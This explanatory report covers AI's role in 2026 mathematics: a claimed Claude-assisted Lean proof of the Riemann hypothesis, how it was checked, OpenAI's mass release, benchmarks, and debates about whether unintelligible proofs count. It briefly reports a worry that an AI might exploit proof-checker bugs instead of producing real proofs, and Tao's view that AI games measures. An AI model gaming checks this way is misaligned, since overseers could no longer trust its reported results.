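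AI did not prove the Riemann hypothesis on its first attempt. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had found a new result about the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof. Three months later, Alpöge announced a proof.

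Alpöge is a number theorist and a junior fellow at Harvard who works at Anthropic. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) summarises his four-page note. According to the note, the work ran from 6 October to 16 November, and the argument goes back to a method Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, where the task is to count the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution, just as (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

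Over the ordinary integers, a repeated zero has no obvious equivalent. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating one using a long chain of theta lifts, a technique for turning a highly symmetric function of one kind into a function of another kind. Each link in the chain tightens the bound on the error in counting primes, but it also adds a cost, and the total cost grows with the square of the number of links. Suppose, as a toy version of this trade-off, that the error E, the number of links m and the length X of the sum over primes satisfy

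E × m ≤ X + m²

When X is a million, a chain of ten links only shows that E is at most 100,000 + 10, or 100,010. A thousand links lower that limit to 2,000, but 100,000 links raise it back to 100,010. The best chain has about √X links and gives an error of about √X, the size the Riemann hypothesis requires. The real proof needs dozens of other arguments to control how much the links add to the limit.

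Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In the note quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admits he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided it throughout. The failed attempt in August fits this view, but Claude may also have improved between August and October. There is also no sign that Alpöge could have found the proof without Claude, since he cannot yet explain parts of the result. The safest conclusion is that a first-rate mathematician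 and an AI together found a proof that neither had found alone.

### How the checks worked

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files rather than a conventional paper. The files contain around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Nobody could read all that in a reasonable time, so confidence in the proof depends on the checks.

A Lean file can compile without proving the intended theorem. Its author might have redefined "Riemann hypothesis" to mean something easier or added an extra axiom, or a bug in Lean might have let a false step through. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled out these problems within a day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. The volunteers put that statement in a separate file, and two independent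 tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matched it exactly.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the other checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reports that every file compiled without errors and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several checkers written independently of Lean's own also accepted the proof. One of them, con-leche, checked nearly 1.5 million declarations in just over three minutes. Sutherland adds that the "generalised" hypothesis, which Alpöge also proved, covers only Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that govern, for example, how many primes end in 3.

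Con-leche matters because AI had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Its creator, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike of such bugs in 2026 and a worry that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof, though he had not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. An error would now have to get past several different programs, including con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

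The proof's length is a poor measure of the problem's difficulty. Alpöge first wrote that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, then said this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Within a week, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines. Volunteers who tried just deleting unused code had removed only about 8%, and their shortened version never compiled (Jay, 2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*).

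### Masullo's manuscript

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript on the same problem. Its author, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had worked on it for 12 years without AI. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) reports that Masullo's supporters had planned to spend another year refining it and consulting experts, but released it early because of the AI proof.

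Masullo starts from a known formula that relates the primes to the zeros of the zeta function. The mathematician Alain Connes had proved a version of it for any finite set of primes, and Masullo tries to extend this to all primes at once. He then measures functions in a coarse way, so that only zeros within a narrow band around the 1/2 line can affect the result. If the band can be made as narrow as one likes, no zeros can lie off the line.

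The draft does not yet prove this. The section that should join the pieces for individual primes contains only the footnote "Include section", and the chapter that should derive the hypothesis is two pages long and leaves some of its theorems unstated. A group of mathematicians who examined the draft also found gaps and incorrect intermediate results. Masullo himself says it is far from ready (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The earlier chapters may contain valuable work, and his approach may still succeed.

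Masullo's 12 years and Alpöge's six weeks are only roughly comparable, because Masullo was one person working on one approach, while Alpöge had a powerful AI and the resources of a large company. But judged by who could settle the hypothesis by November 2026, the person with AI clearly won.

### The October release

The Riemann proof shows what AI could do on one problem with expert guidance. OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence of what AI can do across many problems with little guidance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says that the company gave its model most of the problems in a single prompt.

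OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts, which Liu groups into 372 families of results. Counting each family as one problem solved or advanced, the success rate is

372 ÷ 4,000 = 9.3%

A rate based on manuscripts would be 18%, but it would count some problems more than once. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within days because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Even if the three withdrawals removed three whole families, the rate would fall only to 9.2%.

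More errors may remain. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI system that looks for errors in proofs written in ordinary language, found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Eleven papers are a small sample, and authors can often repair a mistake without changing the main result, so this doesn't mean that most of the release is wrong. But it does suggest giving more weight to the papers that came with Lean code. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that about 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, did.

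The 9.3% figure measures how often one system produced something OpenAI considered worth releasing, on problems OpenAI had selected. It includes partial progress as well as full solutions, and it doesn't show how the model did on the hardest problems. If 400 of the 4,000 problems were easy and the model solved 90% of them, it would need to solve only 12 of the other 3,600 to reach a total of 372. But the release can't have been all easy problems, because it included a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis and the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture.

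The figure also doesn't show how well people would have done. Open problems are unsolved by definition, so everyone starts with a score of zero. Good specialists might have solved many of the 4,000 if they had spent a few months on each. But one person who spent a week on each would need about 77 years to try them all.

### Tests with stated conditions

First Proof avoids several of these difficulties, because its organisers choose the unpublished problems and report the failures. In the second batch, which Tao describes, four systems between them solved seven of the ten problems. At $500 a problem, which is within the reported range, running one system on all ten would cost $5,000, less than three weeks' pay for a researcher earning $100,000 a year.

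Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of research problems, a score of seven would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Comparing the two batches does not measure progress either, because the problems differed and the second batch's score combines four systems. In the first batch, in February, referees judged about five of OpenAI's ten answers correct and accepted six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system. The second batch also included only models that were public by late May, before most of the year's major results.

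FrontierMath, a set of tests run by Epoch AI, is larger. Its hardest standard level, Tier 4, consists of research-level questions whose answers are single exact numbers, so a computer can mark them. The best models scored close to zero in April 2025, about 10% that October and about 90% by the summer of 2026. Yang-Hui He, who helped write the questions, overstates this result when he concludes that AI can now solve a well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. The people who set the questions already knew the answers, and a system can sometimes find the right number without a complete proof.

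Epoch AI's collection of open problems is a better comparison, because nobody knew the answers and experts graded each problem's importance in advance:

| Grade | Problems posed | Solved by autumn 2026 | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| All | 49 | 10 | 20% |

AI solved five of the ten alone, and people working with AI solved the other five. The top two grades contain too few problems to show whether importance makes a problem harder for AI. Still, a fifth is a high share to solve in a few months, since people chose these problems because nobody could solve them.

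The clearest comparison of speed comes from checking an old proof instead of finding a new one. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which was expected to take a team of experts many years. Claude completed the task in eleven days, He reports, by a somewhat different route from that of Buzzard's team.

### Missing failures and disputed credit

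Most of the evidence comes from companies that profit from impressive results. Tao's complaint that they announce successes and not failures applies to nearly everything in the table of 2026 results. If a company tries a thousand famous problems and announces only the three its system solves, the public doesn't learn about the other 997. Google DeepMind's study of Aletheia, in contrast, gives a complete record, in which the system tried 700 Erdős problems and solved four open ones by itself, or 0.6%.

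The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that critics could once ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. But he says people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as the sign of a dangerously capable AI. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one around 2035. Anthropic's models therefore probably didn't succeed just because the problem happened to suit them, though this doesn't show how many other famous problems they tried and failed to solve.

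Jiang and colleagues propose that anyone reporting such a result disclose the exact statement, the model and tools, the computing resources, what people did at each stage and who reviewed the work. These disclosures would help with disputes over credit as well as success rates.

Work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows why. On 8 September, Tristan Buckmaster described his interactions with OpenAI and the progress he and Alpöge had made by building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own solution, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Mathematicians then disputed who deserved credit and whether OpenAI's statement in Lean faithfully captured the problem. OpenAI's solution was also for the version with an outside force, which experts expected to be much easier than the Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics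 Institute offers a million dollars. Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof of 20 November addresses the harder version. It comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but Liu notes that they had not yet released its numerical part.

Human mathematicians also build on each other's published research programmes, so an AI's proof is no less impressive for doing the same. But it would be less impressive if it relied on unpublished work. After OpenAI released solutions to ten problems in August, researchers in the field said some of the key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. If so, people had already done some of what looked like the hardest steps in the AI's solutions.

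The credit is clearer for OpenAI's unit distance solution. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, said that it used some highly non-trivial human mathematics, but that the solution itself had not been credited to a human, "and nor should it be in my view."

### What AI has not solved

P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. For example, checking a completed sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in. Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026) described the question as still open on 3 December. Most experts believe the answer is no, but they disagree about how close a proof is. Scott Aaronson wrote in November that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. Lance Fortnow, another leading complexity theorist, sees no good approach and does not expect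 a proof "by man or machine" in his lifetime.

The search for high-rank elliptic curves shows a different limit. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation in two variables, and its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. But they used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). AI made his technique more productive but didn't replace it. Mathematicians still don't know whether there is a maximum rank.

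These examples show that AI cannot yet solve every problem, even with a perfect verifier and a great deal of computing power. But this limit is not permanent. In August, the Riemann hypothesis would have been on the same list.

### Where "superhuman" now applies

AI clearly exceeds the best mathematicians in the range of problems it can solve quickly. In 2026 it settled leading questions in geometry, algebra, analysis and theoretical computer science, and no living mathematician has done anything comparable in a year. The October release strengthens the case because one model did the work with little guidance.

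The case that AI exceeds the best mathematicians is weaker for the hardest problems. Alpöge and Claude outdid everyone who had tried the Riemann hypothesis over 167 years, but that was a mathematician working with AI. Local smoothing and matrix multiplication are better examples of AI surpassing the best people by itself, since OpenAI credits those proofs to its models. People had still stated the problems and developed much of the mathematics the models used, as they had for every human competitor.

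There is a strong case that AI is cheaper than mathematicians for ordinary research problems, where First Proof puts the cost at hundreds of dollars or less. No one can make the comparison for famous problems until companies publish what they spent on both failed and successful attempts.

AI is not yet better than the best specialist at every problem. It fails on most of the open problems people give it, and Sawin improved on its unit distance proof soon after the proof appeared. Mathematicians also do much more than solve problems, such as deciding which ones are worth stating. But in December 2026, a mathematician with a well-stated problem whose answer can be checked would usually be wise to try an AI before asking even the best colleague.

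## Whether a result that nobody understands counts

After Levent Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians were sure that it was true but couldn't explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "at the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Some mathematicians and philosophers think results like this don't show that AI has surpassed the best people, because the aim of mathematics is human understanding.

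### Whether a proof must be intelligible

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede made this case in December, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof must be intelligible and shareable, so that mathematicians can grasp its ideas and pass them on.
2. A formal certificate, such as Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean, is neither.
3. So the certificate is not the achievement that mathematicians prize, even if the theorem is true.

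De Toffoli and Duede give two reasons for the first premise. A proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can check it themselves. It also contains ideas that other mathematicians can use.

The point about trust hardly applies to Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, and none of them had to take his word or Anthropic's. They did have to trust their computers and the checking programs, but anyone who reads a 900-page proof has to trust their own attention and memory. Duede himself reached a similar conclusion with Kevin Davey in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). They argued that people can't gain mathematical knowledge by pure reasoning from a neural network's output alone, because they can't see how the network works. But they argued that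 people can if a program that follows human rules of proof-checking approves the output, even when the proof is too long for anyone to survey.

The point about ideas is stronger. In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could tell mathematicians whether any statement was true. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) uses the story to explain Rav's view that a proof is worth much more than the theorem it proves, because it contains methods, constructions and links to other problems. A mathematician who had only PYTHIAGORA's answers would have none of these. Alpöge's files are better than such answers because they contain the whole argument, but the ideas are very hard to extract.

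How hard a formal proof is to read depends on how someone writes the code, so the second premise isn't true of every formal proof. Paulson (2023), in *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics*, describes formal proofs his team wrote so that a mathematician who knew the notation could read them without a computer. He added that if machines ever found deep proofs, people would have to insist that the proofs be intelligible. Alpöge's proof did not meet that demand in November. Even his short prose outline made no sense to experts who spoke to Quanta Magazine, and one of them took it seriously only because of the Lean code.

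The argument also doesn't count against many of AI's other results. Mathematicians have explained the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and experts understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Both results meet De Toffoli and Duede's standard.

### Thurston on what mathematics is for

People who hold this view usually cite William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in topology and geometry. In a passage that Tao quotes from the 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, Thurston wrote that the measure of mathematicians' success is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly" about mathematics. He denied in the same essay that they are trying to meet a quota of theorems.

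Thurston had learned this from experience. As a young man he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He expected this to attract people to the subject, but they left it. Mathematicians were advising each other to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time helping others understand his methods, and the field grew. His story is an early example of what can happen when one contributor proves theorems faster than others can absorb them.

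Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding matters to people who only want answers, not just to mathematicians who enjoy it, because people without the relevant understanding often don't know which question to ask. For instance, a company might ask for the fastest route through 40 delivery stops, when a mathematician who understood the business would have seen that it needed a schedule that still worked when a van broke down. Even a perfect answer to the company's question would not help much with planning that schedule.

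### Tao's pipeline

Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* explains why nobody had to choose between answers and understanding in the past. Mathematicians want to solve problems, but also to build theories, train students and add to a shared body of knowledge. Progress on one of these goals usually brought progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem generally had to invent a technique, which students then learned and other people applied elsewhere. The profession could therefore reward the first person to prove a theorem and advance its other goals with little extra effort.

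Tao thinks AI will break this link through Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He thinks AI is especially likely to cause this because generative AI aims at output that looks satisfactory, so it is good at finding ways to meet a measure without achieving what the measure is supposed to track. He adds that AI companies earn money and attention from achievements that are easy to quote, such as the number of open problems solved.

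He then divides problem-solving into five stages:

1. Generate a proof.
2. Verify that it is correct.
3. Explain it clearly.
4. Get other mathematicians to digest and accept it, so that they can use it in their own work.
5. Make it canonical, which means finding the right proof rather than the first one and putting it into the standard theory that students learn.

AI has greatly accelerated the production and verification of proofs. Suppose that mathematicians in some field produce 100 proofs a year, of which they verify 90, explain 60 well, digest 20 and put 5 into textbooks. If AI raises the first two numbers to 10,000 and 9,000 and the others stay the same, the field will produce 8,940 verified proofs a year that nobody has explained well, and still put only 5 into textbooks. Those 5 might be better because there would be more proofs to select from, but someone would have to select them.

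Tao calls this a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance, and expects trouble because journals, prizes and hiring are all set up for scarcity. OpenAI's October release was an early example. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) complains that the company spread its results over almost twice as many files without crediting ideas properly. She argues that anyone who proves a theorem owes the field an explanation of which steps are new, and that badly explained ideas don't enter the canon.

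Polished writing doesn't always help readers understand a proof. Tao says that AI often dwells on trivial steps and hurries through the interesting ones, but he also worries about proofs that read too smoothly. When a human author struggles with a step, it tends to show in the text, perhaps as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down.

His own rule is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. "Incomplete" is a better word than "empty", because a proof can be correct and still need work. By this rule, Alpöge's proof was incomplete when he released it, since he had not mastered large parts of it. But other people could start working on it only because he released it before he had mastered it.

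### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have dealt with an unreadable proof before. The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that any counterexample must contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that a smallest counterexample could not contain any of them, so none exists. Nobody could realistically check the computer's part by hand.

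The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof had always been something a mathematician could survey, meaning read through and take in. He imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius named Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought appealing to a computer had the same form, although people have good evidence that computers are reliable. He did not deny that Appel and Haken had established the four-color theorem, but he concluded that mathematicians now knew a theorem partly through something like an experiment, and that accepting it changed what "proof" meant.

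Most mathematicians came to accept the result anyway. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a proof assistant checked the whole argument. These versions removed most of the remaining doubt about errors, but both still relied on a computer to check the cases. Thurston thought the controversy had always been more about people wanting a proof they could understand than about whether the theorem was true.

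The precedent is good evidence that mathematicians will treat the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes predicted on the day of the announcement that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The precedent is less reassuring about understanding, because Appel and Haken knew why their strategy worked and needed the computer only for the cases, while people are still trying to understand the strategy of the Riemann proof.

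### Building on a theorem without understanding it

A theorem can be useful to people who have no idea how to prove it. In 1976 Gary Miller showed that, if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, repeating a quick test enough times will settle for certain whether a number n is prime. Eric Bach later showed that it is enough to run the test with each whole number up to

2 × (ln n)²

For a 100-digit number, this means about 106,000 tests at most, which a computer can do easily. Since Alpöge's proof covers the version of the hypothesis that Bach needed, the method is now guaranteed to work. The practical gain is small, because a slower method that doesn't need the hypothesis has existed since 2002. But the example shows that a checked theorem can support other results before anyone understands it.

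People can use a theorem if they know only its statement, but they normally need some grasp of the proof to extend its method. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended Alpöge's method to a related hypothesis for whole families of number systems, although Axiom's result still depends on three published theorems. This weakens the claim that an unreadable proof can't lead to further results, but it doesn't show that people understood the method, because an AI may be able to extend a proof that its users can't follow.

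### What people have digested so far

Another reply is that understanding can come later. Sylvia Serfaty, a mathematician who works on equations from physics, expects people to understand AI's proofs in time. Mathematicians have done this with difficult human proofs. Grigori Perelman posted his terse proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and others needed about three years to work through it and write out the details. But Perelman understood his proof and answered questions about it. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine many roles, including having the idea, taking responsibility for it and answering questions. He does not think a language model can fill them all.

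The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was an early test because it was hard to see where it came from. On 21 July, Tao (2026) published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* on his blog. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) notes that Tao disclosed that this account reported ideas he had obtained from AI. Weinreich compares such work to a trick that lets a chess novice beat a grandmaster. The novice plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so if either loses, the novice has "won" a game without understanding it.

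The comparison shows that a person can pass on an explanation without learning from it, but not that Tao did so. Students often learn from explanations they didn't devise. Weinreich's better argument is that people understand best what they have written up themselves. If so, mathematicians who let AI write their papers will lose some understanding even when the papers are clear.

The work on the Riemann proof has moved faster than one might have expected. By the end of November, McBurnett lists:

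- a 265-page exposition that Michael Rubinstein directed and several AI systems wrote, followed by a 45-page outline of the shortened Lean proof;
- a 73-page account that Jimmie Adriazola produced with Claude, which states which steps it still takes on trust;
- an interactive map by Bartosz Naskręcki that links the parts of the argument to the Lean code.

On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. This doesn't mean that the field has understood it. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. An account that takes steps on trust is also still some way from Tao's third stage.

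Few results will get this much attention. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite hard-to-follow proofs and fill in missing citations in OpenAI's other papers. Volunteers may do this for the most interesting papers, but it's hard to see who will do it for hundreds of minor ones, unless AI does.

### Whether AI will explain its own proofs

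Getting AI to explain well is probably harder than getting it to write correct formal proofs. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) argues that turning a formal proof into ordinary sentences is fairly easy, but the result will be just as hard to learn from. A good explanation depends on the reader and what they already know, so the paper predicts that explanation will need human creativity for the foreseeable future. However, it appeared in March, when AI was still solving mostly minor problems, and the expositions that Rubinstein directed are some evidence against this prediction.

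AI's proofs may also be hard to follow because they take unfamiliar routes. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that the more complex a proposition was, the more likely AI was to prove it differently from people. The AI proofs tended to derive results from basic facts where a mathematician would have cited a known shortcut. Readers could learn to expect this partly predictable pattern, much as Tao learned to read a brilliant but difficult colleague by working through his papers.

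Lean can't measure how good an explanation is, but developers could test one by giving it to graduate students and seeing whether they could then prove a related theorem. Such tests would be slow and noisy, but developers could use the results to train AI. If AI's explanations came to score higher than those of human teachers, mathematicians could no longer claim to be better at explaining. People would still be the ones who understood, but that would no longer be evidence that they were better at mathematics.

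### Settling the matter by definition

A definition of proof that requires human understanding can seem to decide the contest between AI and humans in advance, and so can a definition that doesn't require it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, attributes to David Hilbert the definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Alpöge's certificate is a proof under Hilbert's definition but not under De Toffoli and Duede's, and we learn nothing about AI from either verdict.

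Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) draw a more useful distinction between a proof's formal correctness and its epistemic value, meaning how well it does what mathematicians need proofs to do. They argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for epistemic value. Alfred Kempe's supposed proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, was wrong but still valuable, for example. Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later, but he also used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough for any map, and Appel and Haken built on that method almost a century after Kempe's paper.

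McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated Alessandro Masullo's manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. People can read the manuscript, but it doesn't prove the hypothesis. Alpöge's files do prove a theorem, even though almost nobody can read them.

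### Finding truths and serving people

This dispute conflates two questions, whether AI is better than people at finding mathematical truths and whether finding them this way gives people what they want from research. Yates thinks we will look back on the Riemann proof as the moment we realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably their hardest mental endeavour. De Toffoli and Duede call the same proof an empty triumph. Both views could be right if Yates is answering the first question and De Toffoli and Duede are answering the second.

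The evidence on the first question doesn't depend on what mathematics is for. An AI that settles a famous problem has discovered something new, whether or not anyone enjoys or understands the proof. The second question has no single answer, because people want different things from mathematics. Someone who needs to test whether a number is prime wants a guarantee that the answer is right, while a number theorist wants to know why the primes behave as they do.

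The number theorist cares about how much people will understand in ten or twenty years compared with how much they would have understood without AI. An opaque proof could speed up understanding, since a good explanation is easier to look for when you know the theorem is true and have a complete argument to study. It could also slow understanding down if universities stop training people who could explain such proofs.

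Weinreich argues that mathematicians value doing mathematics for its own sake, as athletes value playing well, and that papers matter mainly as evidence that someone has done it. If he's right, better AI can't give mathematicians what they value, because they have to do the mathematics themselves. But this has no bearing on how good AI is at mathematics, and a public that pays for theorems may not want to pay people to do mathematics for its own sake.

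Several mathematicians would therefore change what the profession rewards. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants "motivated explanations", which show why an idea is a natural one to try, to earn the kind of credit that proofs of open problems have earned. The Clay Mathematics Institute has a more immediate decision to make, which is whether the Riemann proof earns its million-dollar prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from before AI and that the institute had not decided whether to pay, as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

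## Whether AI can choose questions and invent theories

People had stated almost every problem that AI solved in 2026 before an AI attempted it. Those solutions are therefore weak evidence about whether AI can decide what is worth asking, or invent the concepts that an answer needs. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), Shalyt, Regev and colleagues sort discoveries in physics by what is new about them:

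| What is new | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or capability | The transistor; the solution of Einstein's equations that revealed black holes | Predicting how proteins fold; forecasting the weather |
| An equation or law | Kepler's laws; the Standard Model of particle physics | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| A mathematical framework | Calculus; general relativity | None by July 2026 |

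This is a very high bar. The Standard Model, physicists' best-tested account of particles and forces, counts only as a new law, so most Nobel laureates in physics never invented a framework either. Suppose physicists have invented 20 frameworks in the past 350 years, or one every 17.5 years on average. If frameworks arrive at random, any three-year period has about an 84% chance of containing none. AI has been doing serious research for less time than that, so it could be inventing frameworks at the same rate as all human physicists combined and still have no entry in the last row.

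The gap also reflects what people have built AI to do. Human physics moved roughly from predicting eclipses by their cycles, to laws such as Kepler's, to principles such as Einstein's. AI has moved in the opposite direction, from early programs such as BACON, which looked for equations, to the best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, which predict very accurately without producing laws. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this to incentives, since an accurate prediction is useful even if nobody understands it. If they're right, few teams have seriously tried to build an AI that invents frameworks.

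Shalyt and colleagues think AI can be creative, citing AlphaGo's Move 37 and the counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. They think it lacks a sense of how hard an idea will be to carry out, whether it will prove useful and whether anyone could test it. A model that has learned to give answers people approve of tends to move towards the consensus when experts disagree with it. This is sensible for most purposes, but it would have led Einstein to give up on relativity, which he worked on for about a decade.

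### Candidates since July

The best candidate since then comes from mathematics. Claude's decisive idea in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a new combination of two existing techniques, theta lifts and Stepanov's method. Axiom has already extended it to a related hypothesis, and a combination that keeps solving other problems can grow into a framework. For now it looks more like a powerful method than a framework, because it settled a question Riemann had posed and has not yet changed which questions mathematicians ask.

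Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, takes a similar view of the unit distance result. He called it a real conceptual advance, according to a September 2026 article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily on whether AI can make an Einstein-style breakthrough. He thought the AI had introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, though it still drew on ideas from the existing literature.

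In physics, the closest AI has come to inventing a theory may be the work of Denario, a system of cooperating AI agents. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues report that Denario identified the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of "ghosts", a kind of unphysical behaviour. Symmetries can be the basis of a theory, as one is in general relativity. But people chose the theories and told Denario what to look for.

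Jimenez and colleagues expect this division of labour to last. They think AI excels at exploring the "adjacent possible", the ideas already latent in what people know, but that framing meaningful questions remains deeply human. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, stresses that people's role can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Both accounts leave the choice of objective to people, but they differ on whether that choice is central to science or only a small remaining part of it.

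An AI may already have invented a framework without anyone noticing. Mathematicians took decades to see what they could do with Galois's ideas, and OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 manuscripts.

### Training a model on the past

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a more direct test. Researchers would train a language model only on what people knew by 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

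The choice of cutoff year matters a good deal because a model with a 1911 cutoff could have read about the step that Zahavy regards as the crucial jump, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, which Einstein published in 1907. Einstein had also already concluded that gravity should bend light. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the mathematics of curved spaces that Einstein would need. Getting from there to general relativity would still be remarkable, but a cutoff of 1906 would also test whether a model could discover the equivalence itself.

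Telling a modern model to forget what happened after 1911 isn't enough, because such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Several teams have therefore trained small models from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists two with cutoffs close to 1911. One is a Ranke-4B model with a 1913 cutoff. Models in that family have 4 billion adjustable numbers and were trained on 80 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The other, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913.

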